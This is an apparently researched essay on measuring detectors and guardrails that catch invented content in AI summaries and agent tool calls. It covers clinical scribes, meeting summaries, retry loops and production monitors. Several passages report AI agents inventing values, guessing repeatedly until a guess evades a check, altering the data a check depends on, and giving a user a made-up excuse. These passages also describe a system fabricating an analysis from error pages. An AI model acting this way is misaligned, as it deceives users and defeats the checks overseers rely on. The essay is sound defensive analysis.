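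A checker may also need more than one relevant passage, because people change their minds. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who proposes a thumb splint and immediately changes the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two commercial AI scribes, which write up consultations, recorded the splint as applied. A checker that retrieved only the proposal would probably accept that record. For an action item, the checker should read on from the proposal to see whether anyone accepted, changed or withdrew it.

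The third step also needs a rule for claims that are only partly right. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) uses three labels, "supported", "incomplete" and "fabricated". Over 60% of the summary segments were incomplete or fabricated, but that figure includes omissions as well as inventions, so it can't be used as a rate of invention.

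### How well classifiers and judges do this

Simple methods can do surprisingly well on some texts. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) tested several on short promotional hotel descriptions written by a language model. About 20 people judged each of 120 descriptions, and the researchers compared each method's score with the share of people who saw an error. The correlation was 0.63 for plain word overlap and 0.67 for the best entailment classifier. It was only 0.08 for an older entailment classifier, so methods of the same type can perform very differently.

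Word overlap probably does well here because an invented hotel feature tends to add words that aren't in the source. For example, one of the study's planted errors gives a Dubai hotel a view of the Hudson River. The invented training task, however, reuses words from the meeting, so the result is unlikely to carry over to action items.

Recent language models do better on news summaries. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash a summary and its source article, and asked for the first unsupported passage and a reason. On two standard datasets, the models agreed with the existing human labels in 86% to 89% of cases. Each check used a single question about the whole summary, without first splitting it into claims.

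Two results on clinical text, both from 2026, are also encouraging. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. That figure isn't a false-positive rate, and a checker that accepted every statement would do as well if about 93% of them were supported. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges could tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The same kind of judge scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with something missing. Inventions are easier to check for than omissions because the judge has a specific claim to look up.

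### What the meeting studies counted

The best-known annotated data on errors in meeting summaries is QMSum Mistake, which Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, built from academic, business and parliamentary meetings. It has 200 summaries, 169 with errors and 31 without, labelled for nine error types:

- redundancy
- incoherence
- poor language
- partial omission
- total omission
- wrong references to people or things
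- hallucination
- wrong structure
- irrelevance

Hallucination covers both misrepresenting what someone said and adding content that isn't in the transcript, so it would include a misquoted budget figure as well as an invented action item. The definition of omission specifically mentions missing "decisions or actions", but the definition of hallucination doesn't specifically mention invented ones.

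GPT-4 Turbo detected hallucinations with 72% accuracy when given a separate prompt for each error type and told to reason first. Always answering "yes" would have scored 62%, because 62% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Across all error types and prompts, the average false-positive rate was between 12% and 15%.

For each error type, MESA, a follow-up system from the same group, lists possible errors, rates how serious each one is, and then scores the summary from 0 to 5. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024) tested it on 170 of these summaries with eight error types, after merging the two kinds of omission. The three steps raised balanced accuracy on hallucination from 71.0% to 77.6%, which was still the lowest of the eight. The others were between 87% and 95%. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so their accuracy figures are mainly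 of historical interest.

P-MESA, from September 2025, evaluates whether a summary suits a particular reader. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues compared it with six trained annotators on 48 summaries, and it reached at least 89% balanced accuracy on all seven criteria. For factuality, the criterion closest to invented content, its balanced accuracy was 91.7%. It missed 7.2% of factual errors and had a false-positive rate of 9.4%. At those rates, if 10% of summaries had a factual error, about half of the summaries it flagged for factuality would contain one.

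The test covered only 48 summaries. If half of them were factually sound, a 9.4% false-positive rate would mean about two false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. P-MESA also scores each summary as a whole, so if it flagged a list of twelve tasks, Priya would still have to work out which one nobody had agreed to.

None of these three studies counts invented action items separately, and no published study of meetings seems to do so. FRAME comes closest. It labels each extracted fact as a decision, an action item, an insight or context, but doesn't report how many of the action items were things nobody had agreed to do. Nobody can therefore say what share of AI-written action items are invented, or what false-positive rate a detector has on them.

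### Invented plans in clinical notes

Clinical notes are the nearest substitute, because they usually end with a plan that lists tests, prescriptions and follow-ups. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), an analysis of user feedback, mentions clinicians' complaints about fabricated information and errors in the assessment and plan, but complaints can't be used to estimate how often these errors occur.

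Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences from 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%), of which 84 could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Fabrication was the most common type (82 sentences) and occurred mainly in the plan section of the notes.

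However, the paper gives no count of invented plan items. It reports that major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms section (5.2%). If these were shares of all major hallucinations, they would add up to only 37%, and the few remaining sections couldn't make up the rest. The 21% may instead be the share of hallucinations in the plan that were major. The 450 notes also came from only 25 consultations, each written up under 18 setups, so they provide less evidence than 450 separate consultations would.

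Fox and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for errors. Two other model instances then tried to refute each candidate error that the first model rated important, and a third model broke ties. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31% of notes contained at least one of these.

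Forty-six findings concern plans, and 44 of them were rated critical. In 32, a scribe recorded a planned test as already done, such as a heart tracing that the patient still had to book. In the other 14, it recorded an option as an order. For example, one clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

The 14 findings most resemble the training task, because in each one a possibility became a commitment. They came from only four consultations, and several searches could report the same error, so there may be fewer than 14 separate mistakes. The count also depends on how strictly the panel reads. The panel upheld only 4.5% of the 552 candidates from a search for plans or possibilities written up as done or definite, compared with 24.6% for plain fabrications. People can often disagree about how firmly someone meant a suggestion, while it is fairly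 easy to check whether the transcript contains a fact.

To measure the effect of strictness, Fox and colleagues had one of the panel's models review 1,295 candidate errors again with a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note was filed. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Of the 115 notes involved, 27.8% had at least one error under the full strict panel, compared with 96.5% under the lenient instruction.

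### A plan that nobody mentioned

The effect is just as large when the disagreement is about what counts as support. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), from the research team of the vendor Augnito, compared two LLM judges on notes from 100 consultations. The literal judge flagged any claim that nobody had stated in the consultation, which gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2% for the notes. The second judge accepted reasonable medical inferences and could look up medical terms, which gave a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

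If the human labels are right, the literal judge had a false-positive rate of at least 28%, or about 25 of every 90 sound claims. This minimum assumes that the judge caught every real hallucination. Many of the false positives were clearly unreasonable, such as flagging "lisinopril" when the patient had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril.

One plan item that is harder to dismiss recommends considering a referral to a stomach specialist if symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned a referral. The literal judge flagged the item, but the second judge accepted it as standard care. The second judge's instructions conflict here. They allow plans that follow medical guidelines, but they also require it to flag any procedure that nobody mentioned, and the full sentence in the note also includes an endoscopy.

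The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is weaker evidence for the second judge than it looks, since two readers can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. The paper also argues that this judge still catches real fabrications, such as a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the paper's sample note. That note does turn "smoked for about fifteen years" into a "15 pack-year history", which assumes a pack a day, and the paper's breakdown of claims leaves this out.

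A lenient rule is easier to defend for a medical note than for a task tracker, because medicine has written guidelines for what usually comes next and a doctor is supposed to review the plan before signing it. If Priya's agent added "Test the corrected export file" to the tracker, the advice would be sensible, but the entry would falsely imply that someone had agreed to do it. An agent could list such ideas as suggestions, with no owner or date.

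### How often people agree

Annotators agree most when they can compare an output with a correct answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the answers of 17 language models against verified answers and evidence. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98.

Agreement is much lower on ordinary conversations. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had three trained annotators label 200 real chatbot conversations, and the annotators' kappa was 0.59. One annotator then labelled another 200 conversations alone. The published hallucination rate of 31.4% therefore depends partly on one person's judgement, and trained annotators often disagreed on this task.

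The meeting studies report better agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.78 for QMSum Mistake and 0.79 for the version used with MESA. But these figures are averages over all the error types. The annotators also rated whole summaries, so two people could both give a summary a poor score for hallucination while objecting to different sentences.

In their hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers to mark the exact words that were wrong in 496 descriptions, with two people marking each description. They then treated one group's marks as correct and scored the other group's marks against them.

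| | Short source texts | Long source texts |
|---|---|---|
| F1, same type of error and overlapping words | 0.11 | 0.19–0.20 |
| F1, overlapping words only | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Marks with no overlapping mark from the other group | 71–72% | 62–69% |

If one group of annotators had been a detector and the other the reference, roughly two thirds of the detector's flags would have counted as false alarms. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemma 3 also marked errors in the same texts, but only GPT-4o and Gemma 3 were scored against the human marks. Measured by overlapping words, both models matched the human marks less well overall than the two groups matched each other, though GPT-4o came close on the short texts. Because the labels are so poor, a low score is only weak evidence that a model detects errors badly.

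The company's own experts examined 60 of the marks and found no real error in 32. Only 24% of the workers passed the study's attention checks, although the researchers had run three pilots and offered a bonus for passing. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as false when they couldn't find it quickly in a long text. Someone checking a task against an hour-long transcript could easily make the same mistake.

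Expert annotators also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical documents were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa's.

### When people see a model's reasons

Labels can also change when people see a model's explanation. Atasoy and colleagues collected the cases in which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the existing label didn't all agree. Two of the researchers then judged these cases again while looking at the old label and both models' reasons. The share of summaries labelled as hallucinated rose on both datasets, from 18.4% to 20.5% on SummEval and from 51.9% to 56.2% on QAGS-C.

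The SummEval figure understates the change, because the researchers reviewed only the first 100 of 242 disputed cases. Those 100 account for the whole rise. If the other 142 changed at the same rate, the share would be about 23.5%.

For QAGS-C they reviewed all 41 disputed cases, and the published counts are enough to work out each model's error rates before and after.

| | False-positive rate, old labels | False-positive rate, new labels | Recall, old labels | Recall, new labels |
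|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.7% (11 of 113) | 1.0% (1 of 103) | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2% (16 of 113) | 1.0% (1 of 103) | 89% | 94% |

Both models' verdicts stayed the same when the labels changed. Both would raise far too many false alarms for a guardrail that blocks actions if judged by the old labels, but they look excellent under the new ones.

It isn't clear which labels are more accurate. The models may have found real errors that the original annotators missed, which is plausible for small details in a long article. But a confident explanation can also persuade people to accept a flag they would otherwise have rejected. On SummEval, both models flagged 34 summaries that the original annotators had considered sound, and the reviewers agreed with the models every time. Nobody reviewed the same cases without seeing the models' reasons, so the study can't separate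 the two effects.

The procedure also favoured the models in two ways. When the reviewers couldn't agree, a majority of five labels decided the case, and two of those came from the models. Nobody reviewed the cases where both models agreed with the original label, so a summary containing an invention stayed in the data as sound if all three labels were wrong.

Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked their own results. Two clinicians between them reviewed 33 findings that the panel had upheld and 13 that it had refuted, without knowing which were which. They judged 45 of the 46 to be genuine errors, including all 13 refuted ones. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to accept whatever is presented to them as a possible error. Including claims known to be sound would help, because it would reveal whether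 reviewers "confirmed" errors in those too.

### What missed inventions do to the false-positive rate

When annotators overlook an invention, a detector that catches it gets a false alarm on its record. Suppose they miss a share $b$ of inventions, never mislabel sound items, and make mistakes unrelated to the detector's. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and true false-positive rate $F$, the measured false-positive rate is

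$$F_{\text{measured}} = \frac{(1-\pi)F + \pi b R}{(1-\pi) + \pi b}$$

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and an actual false-positive rate of 1%, and annotators miss one invention in five. The measured false-positive rate would be 9.7% on a test set where 35% of items are invented, but 1.4% on traffic where 2% are. A test set with many inventions can therefore make a good detector look unusable, and a team that raises the threshold to lower the measured rate will miss inventions it would otherwise have caught.

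Annotators who mark too much mainly lower a detector's measured recall, as does a judge that flags too much. If about half of the marked passages are sound, as in the experts' check of the hotel descriptions, even a perfect detector will have a measured recall of only about 50%.

The correction for imperfect labels can account for careless mistakes if a more careful reader relabels a sample. But when people disagree about the definition, such as whether an unmentioned referral counts as invented, the correction doesn't work because there is no agreed answer to calibrate against. It is then more honest to report a false-positive rate under each definition.

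For action items, a team could reduce both problems by asking annotators separately about the owner, the deadline and whether somebody accepted the task. Annotators should usually agree on the owner and the deadline, because they can look them up. To show that somebody accepted the task, they could quote the words used, before seeing any model's verdict. If the team then shows them the model's reasons and collects a second set of labels, it can calculate the false-positive rate from each set and see how much the rate depends on the explanation.

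## Experiments with the check inside a running agent

A test on stored calls ends with the verdict, but in a running agent the verdict goes back into the conversation and influences the agent's next call. Two checks with the same recall and false-positive rate can therefore give Priya quite different results, depending on what her agent does after a flag.

### The flag-and-retry loop

Suppose a guardrail looks up each recipient of Priya's email in her contact list.

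1. The agent proposes the email to Elena, Marcus and Sofia, with Dana in copy.
2. The guardrail holds the call and flags Sofia.
3. The application returns an error in place of the tool's normal result, saying that Sofia's address is not in the contact list.
4. The agent reads the error and continues. If it writes another call, the guardrail checks that one too.

| What the agent does next | Verdict on the new call | Result |
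|---|---|---|
| Removes Sofia | Passes | The notes go out, with Dana still in copy |
| Asks Priya about Sofia | Passes, once Priya answers | The same, unless Priya also notices Dana |
| Gives up | No call to check | The client gets no notes |
| Guesses another address for Sofia | Flags it again | Another round of the loop |
| Puts Tom in Sofia's place | Passes | The notes go to a colleague nobody named |

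A stored test would record the same correct catch in all five cases.

### An accurate critic that made an agent worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict at each step whether an agent's run would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,372 stored examples. They then let it undo a running agent's latest action whenever it put the chance of failure above 60%. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the success rate fell from 64% to 38% for MiniMax-M2.1 and from 57% to 53% for Qwen-3-8B, and stayed at 70% for GLM-4.7.

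The damage came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded right away. The agent typically abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which led to more interruptions. With Qwen, random interruptions at the critic's rate gave 49% success, and the critic's own interruptions gave 51% in the same comparison. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the interruptions themselves rather than their timing.

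Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without the check, $r$ the share of those that the check rescues, and $d$ the share of successful tasks that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 50-task pilot with Qwen gave a failure rate of 89%, with $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula correctly predicted a gain, which was 2.8 percentage points in the full test. An agent that usually succeeds has much less room for error. If it fails on 10% of tasks and the check rescues 12% of those, the check must spoil fewer than 1.3% of the other tasks to do any good.

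Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot with and without the check before deployment. The pilot would reveal a result as bad as MiniMax's. But if the agent fails 10% of tasks, 50 tasks will include only about five failures, too few to estimate $r$.

The same inequality applies to individual flags, with precision in place of $p$. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) shows this with an old, weak model doing maths problems. The detector's precision was 87.6%, but a second attempt corrected only 12.3% of the flagged wrong answers and got 74.6% of the flagged correct ones wrong. Replacing all 540 flagged answers added eight correct answers across 1,319 problems, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

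Both studies measure task success, so blocking a harmful action counts for nothing unless the agent also completes the task. But Priya benefits from stopping the copy to an outside lawyer even if the agent then gives up. An experiment with a guardrail should therefore report how many harmful actions got through as well as how many tasks were completed.

### SPARC on airline bookings

Wright and colleagues tested SPARC, IBM's combination of schema rules and LLM judges, on the airline tasks of τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to handle requests such as cancellations. When SPARC rejected an action, the agent tried again with SPARC's feedback. The baseline was the same agent without SPARC, and both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

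| Measure | Without SPARC | With SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 0.470 | 0.485 |
| Success on all of four attempts | 0.260 | 0.300 |

The airline set has only 50 tasks, and these figures are consistent with four runs of each. If so, 97 of the 200 runs succeeded with SPARC, up from 94 without it, and 15 tasks succeeded in all four runs, up from 13.

There were too few runs to establish a gain. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference on one attempt would be 5 percentage points, more than three times the difference itself. The standard error is probably closer to 3 or 4 points because both versions faced the same tasks, but that is still larger than the difference. Reliably detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would take roughly 10,000 runs of each version.

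On the four-attempt measure, SPARC at best gained two tasks and lost none. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance half the time. At least six tasks would have to change, all in SPARC's favour, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Wright and colleagues emphasise that the gain grows with the number of attempts, and conclude that SPARC helps most with runs that nearly succeed. That may be true, but both measures come from the same runs, so the second does not separately confirm the first. Arithmetic alone can also produce a larger gain on four attempts. If a check raises a task's chance of success from 90% to 95%, the chance of four successes in a row rises from 66% to 81%.

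The component list on ALTK's website advertises a 15% improvement in repeated success across three models. GPT-4o's rise from 0.260 to 0.300 is a 15% relative increase, so for that model at least, the advertised figure may refer to those two extra tasks.

The benchmark itself has faults. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the airline set lists ambiguous requests, impossible dates and answer keys that contradict the airline's policy, for example by requiring a forbidden cancellation. A guardrail that correctly stops such a cancellation lowers the agent's score. SPARC also looks for other kinds of errors, so even a solid gain in the score wouldn't show that it had stopped invented values.

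### StateMirror's repairs

In a controlled test, Shan and colleagues took 100 hallucinated calls from four coding agents and gave each agent its original context, the faulty call and StateMirror's warning. The agents repaired 95 of the calls, meaning that the condition in the warning no longer failed. Seven of the 95 replacements contained a new false assumption, so 88 calls were repaired without introducing one.

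Of the five failures, one repeated the original mistake. In the other four, the agent replaced a name the package didn't define with a similar name that it didn't define either.

StateMirror then ran with a live agent, in a mode that blocks a call only if the call needs the missing item. For instance, this mode allows a command that names a missing file if the command creates that file. In 46 cases, the hallucination recurred and StateMirror blocked it. In 45 of those (97.8%, 95% interval about 89% to nearly 100%), the agent's first replacement call cleared the warning and ran successfully.

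These repair rates are impressive, but both tests cover only genuine errors, so neither measures how often a false warning makes the agent spoil a correct call ($d$ in the formula). Errors in this task were also unusually easy to repair, because the warning was about a fact in the workspace and the agent could look for the right file or name. An agent could not check in the same way whether Priya wanted to copy in Dana, because nothing in her workspace records that.

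Another experiment measured how blocking flagged calls affects whole tasks. Shan and colleagues ran an agent on 475 tasks with StateMirror only logging its warnings, and found 79 runs with a warning that justified blocking. They replayed each of these runs up to the flagged call, blocked it, and let the agent continue.

| Average over 79 tasks | Warnings only logged | Calls blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
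| Agent time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| Tasks solved | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Replaying the start of each run is a good design because both versions reach the flagged call in the same state. But the experiment had no third version in which the agent continued from that point again without a block, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Time is the least reliable measure because, as Shan and colleagues note, it also depends on how busy the model's provider is.

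The savings apply only to the 79 tasks with a warning. If the other 396 runs took about as long on average as these did, the time saved over all 475 would be less than 3%.

The equal number of solved tasks is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss, because blocking could have made some tasks succeed and as many others fail. If five tasks changed in each direction, the 95% interval for the effect on success would extend about 8 percentage points on either side of zero. The result also suggests that blocking mainly saves effort here, since most of these calls would have failed with an error anyway.

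### A vague rejection and a named argument

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh come closest to testing a guardrail against invented values in a running agent. To find out whether an agent can use the Latent Critic's verdict to correct itself, they compared three versions on 500 tasks in which a simulated user leaves out details. The first had no check. In the second, the system told the agent only that it had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the third, the system also named the argument at fault. The second and third versions used the same detector.

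They compare the values in executed calls with the values the user wanted, and don't count prevented actions directly. The table adds an estimate, calculated from their precision and recall, of how many wrong values the agent executed for every 100 values the tasks required.

| | No check | Vague rejection | Named argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
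| Required values executed correctly | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Wrong values executed per 100 required | 55 | 21 | 24 |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Sound calls wrongly blocked | n/a | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Runs with a block that recovered | n/a | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Average failed retries | n/a | 1.47 | 1.06 |

The vague notice and the message naming the argument each prevented roughly 60% of the wrong values. Without a check, the agent executed 55 of every 100 required values correctly. That number fell to 42 with the vague notice, but barely fell when the message named the argument.

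The effect on completed tasks is less certain. The rise from 16.4% to 22.1% is a little over twice its standard error, but the 1.8-point difference between the two messages could easily be due to chance.

On stored calls, the critic's written verdicts had a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In the live loop, the same detector wrongly blocked 9.4% of sound calls when the error message was vague and 2.9% with the other message. Presumably the vague message led the agent to write more unusual calls, which the detector handled worse. A false-positive rate from stored calls can't predict the live rate, because the wording of the error message changes which calls the detector has to judge.

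On 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools, the agent completed only about 2% in every version. Both messages still roughly halved the number of wrong values executed, from 24 to 13 per 100 required values. But the detector also blocked 13% to 16% of sound calls. Only 27% of failed runs contained an invented value or a wrong tool, so no check for invention could have prevented the other failures.

Even when the agent was told which argument was the problem, 63% of runs with a block never recovered. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh publish a few of these runs. In one, the user asks for a meeting with Sarah, and the agent invents the date, time and duration. After the block, it asks about the day and time but invents the duration again. After the second block, it tells the user, "I am having trouble accessing the calendar system right now". This excuse is also invented, but a check on tool calls can't catch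 it because it appears in a message to the user.

In another run, the user asks for an alarm without giving a time. The agent tries 6 a.m. on three weekdays, then 7 a.m. every day, then gives up. The error message had named both the time and the days, so naming the faulty arguments doesn't ensure that the agent asks the user about them. Adding "ask the user for the time" to the message would be worth testing.

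More detail does not always help either. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced a generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%. Both models still did worse than they had with no warning. The difference may be that "ungrounded: date" identifies a specific gap, whereas a model asked to explain a predicted failure may have to make up a reason.

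The recovery rate also gives a rough limit on how much damage false alarms can do before returning flagged calls stops helping. If 2% of calls contained inventions, about 24% of the critic's flags would be right. If the agent also repairs 37% of the calls it should repair, then by the inequality for individual flags, returning flagged calls increases the number of completed tasks only if the agent spoils fewer than 12% of the sound calls returned to it. Nobody has published that figure for the critic.

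### Retries that slip past the check

Each retry gives the agent another chance to invent something the check doesn't catch. Let $R$ be the check's recall, and $g$ the chance that the agent responds to a block with another guess. If each guess has the same chance of detection, independently of the others, the probability that an invention eventually gets through is

$$\frac{1-R}{1-gR}$$

A check with 85% recall that only blocks actions lets 15% of inventions through. If the agent guesses again after half of all blocks, the share rises to 26%. Limiting the agent to one retry lowers it to 21%. With no limit, an agent that always guesses again will eventually get an invention past the check.

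Guesses aren't really independent, and the problem is different when the check is a rule. A contact lookup will reject Sofia's address every time the agent submits it, but it will accept any real contact. Retries therefore push the agent towards mistakes the lookup can't detect, such as replacing Sofia with Tom.

An agent may also be able to change the data that the check relies on. In one of Shan and colleagues' runs, StateMirror blocked a script because it imported a package that didn't exist, and the agent then created the missing definitions. That is a legitimate fix for a test script, but if Priya's agent can edit her contacts, it could respond to the same kind of error by adding Sofia. The lookup should therefore use a copy of her contacts from before the run started.

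An LLM judge's verdict on the same call can vary, so an agent may pass the check by resubmitting the call unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about pipelines that rerun an unreliable check until it passes and don't record the attempts. A growing share of the accepted items then passes by luck. An application can avoid this by storing the first verdict on each value and reusing it if the agent submits that value again.

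The best measurements of this effect come from programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find wrong solutions the first set had missed. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, partly because problems that need many attempts tend to be harder. When they included a penalty for wrong solutions, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer, and for weak models it could be zero.

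Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same relationship on three sets of programming problems, so it isn't just a result of the older study's choice of tasks.

Those models made each attempt from scratch, without learning why the last one had failed. An agent that receives a reason could do better, because it knows what to fix, or worse, because it knows what the check objects to. None of the three guardrail experiments included labels for the values that passed on a retry, so they don't show which happens. The closest figure comes from the 79 coding tasks, where 73 first replacements cleared StateMirror's warning but seven of those still failed to run, possibly for reasons unrelated to invention. For emails and action items, the risk is still theoretical, with no measured rate.

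It is still a good reason to treat a retry with more suspicion than a first attempt. Suppose a check has a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. If 2% of first calls are invented, about 0.3% of the first calls that pass will be invented. If 40% of retries are invented, which is plausible for an agent that tends to guess, nearly 10% of the retries that pass will be invented. A pass is then about 30 times as likely to be wrong on a retry as on a first call, so after one failed retry it would usually be better to ask Priya than to let the agent try again.

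## Evidence from guardrails in production

Researchers choose how much invented content a benchmark contains, but in production the base rate depends on the agent's ordinary work, the inputs change as users ask for new things, and somebody has to deal with every flag. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports 73% precision and 69% recall for a guardrail on deliberately difficult test cases, and warns against treating these as production rates without a separate sample of real traffic.

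Production calls don't come with labels. A team can examine the calls its check flagged, but normally nobody examines the calls that passed, so the team can measure the check's precision but not its recall. Most published production figures don't include recall. The most candid account describes a system whose detector never flagged anything once it was live.

### An observer that must quote its evidence

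*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an agent system that writes regular digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the same system, Wu found that about 70% of its silent failures were discovered only when a person read the finished product, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. In the most dangerous failures, the system turned an internal error into fluent text. It once received error pages and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist.

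Wu's observer looks for such text once a day. It reads finished outputs, so unlike a guardrail it can't stop an action, and a faulty text may go unread for up to 24 hours.

1. Five rules in code search the text for error codes, strong claims that rest on blogs or social media, exact phrases from past fabrications, far-fetched comparisons without an evidence label, and filler such as headings with nothing under them.
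2. If a rule fires, a language model judges the text. It looks for unsupported claims, answers to questions nobody asked, error messages treated as news, and filler shaped like content.
3. The judge must quote its evidence. Code searches the text for each quotation and discards any that does not appear there word for word.
4. If an accusation by the judge has no quotation left, the software changes the judge's verdict to clean.

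The third step is a cheap defence against judges that invent evidence, although an accurate quotation can still fail to support the accusation.

Wu adopted the word-for-word rule after the observer wrongly reported that a complete text broke off mid-word. The observer had read only the first 2,000 characters, and that sample ended mid-word. The rule might not have prevented this error, because the last words of the sample also appear in the full text. Wu's other remedy, telling the judge that it is reading a sample, addresses the error more directly.

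### Six known patterns and four new ones

Wu and an AI assistant labelled 24 past incidents by whether a program that reads outputs could have detected them. They judged three fully detectable, five partly detectable, and 16 undetectable, mostly because those incidents left no text to read, as when a process dies silently. Even a perfect program of this kind would therefore have caught at most a third of the incidents.

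Wu then tested the five rules, without the judge, on 14 texts.

| Texts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of failure | 6 of 6 |
| New kinds of failure | 0 of 4 |
| Sound texts | 0 of 4 |

The first two results largely follow from how Wu chose the texts. The rules came from the known failures, and no rule existed for the new failures. The four sound texts are too few to rule out even a false-positive rate of 50%.

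In a more informative part of the test, Wu disabled the rule responsible for catching each known case and confirmed that the system then missed that case. This showed that every rule the test relied on had an effect. The system had once spent months running 67 checks that turned out to be executing empty strings.

Wu suggests that the judge might catch new kinds of failure. By default, though, the judge runs only after a rule has fired, so the observer can't catch anything that the rules miss. For example, one of the four new cases, a fabricated conference acceptance, triggers no rule and would never reach the judge.

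### Quiet days in shadow mode and live

Wu started the observer in shadow mode. On the first run, one rule flagged a star rating that about ten sources repeat for good reason. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer flagged nothing during the official 26-day shadow period that followed.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu had set three criteria for going live:

- no recurring false alarm that was still unfixed
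- at least one confirmed catch, or no flags at all
- almost no judge calls on clean days

The observer met all three criteria, but a program that never flags anything would also meet them. The second criterion is too weak for a check with unknown recall. Preparing for the decision was still useful, because Wu found two faults while checking that the live setting worked. The observer's launcher never loaded the setting, and the observer's own tests had been adding fake failures to the production history for about two months.

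The observer then ran live for 12 counted days, from 27 July to 7 August 2026, and flagged nothing, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Wu reported it as undefined, as promised in advance, instead of claiming that the observer had no false positives. Wu's summary describes the rules of analysis as fixed before the live period began, but they are dated 31 July, four days after it began. This made no difference because there were no flags to classify. The judge had nothing to review in either period, so neither tested the word-for-word rule.

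The following weeks suggest that there were errors to catch during the observer's twelve days without a flag. By 5 October, the observer had logged another 56 live entries, again without a flag. During that time, Wu found an invented reliability label in a routine nightly report, along with a social media source rated higher than it deserved. The observer had missed both, and Wu wrote a sixth rule to cover them that day. The same reports also described 19 sources as analysed in depth, although four of them had never reached the model.

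The observer also failed silently in ten ways of its own:

| What went wrong | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|
| It looked in the wrong place and scanned three disabled jobs | 5 days |
| It called a complete text truncated | One report |
| Trial runs wrote scores into the production record | Until an audit |
| Its tests added fake failures to the production history | About 2 months |
| Its launcher didn't load the live setting | Until Wu prepared to go live |
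| Its reports stated that flags affected quality scores, but they couldn't | 1 day |
| It displayed the judge's confidence that a text was sound as confidence that it was faulty | Found before it affected any data |
| It would have recorded success even if it had failed to save its report | Found in an audit |
| It reported a fault in a filter for duplicate links that was working | Two false reports |
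| It would have recorded a day of total failure as free of serious problems | Found in an audit |

People found these by auditing the code, checking the data and reading the observer's reports sceptically. Several concern the records a team would use to calculate a production rate, so a published rate can be wrong even if the detector works perfectly.

### AgentFixer on IBM's CUGA agent

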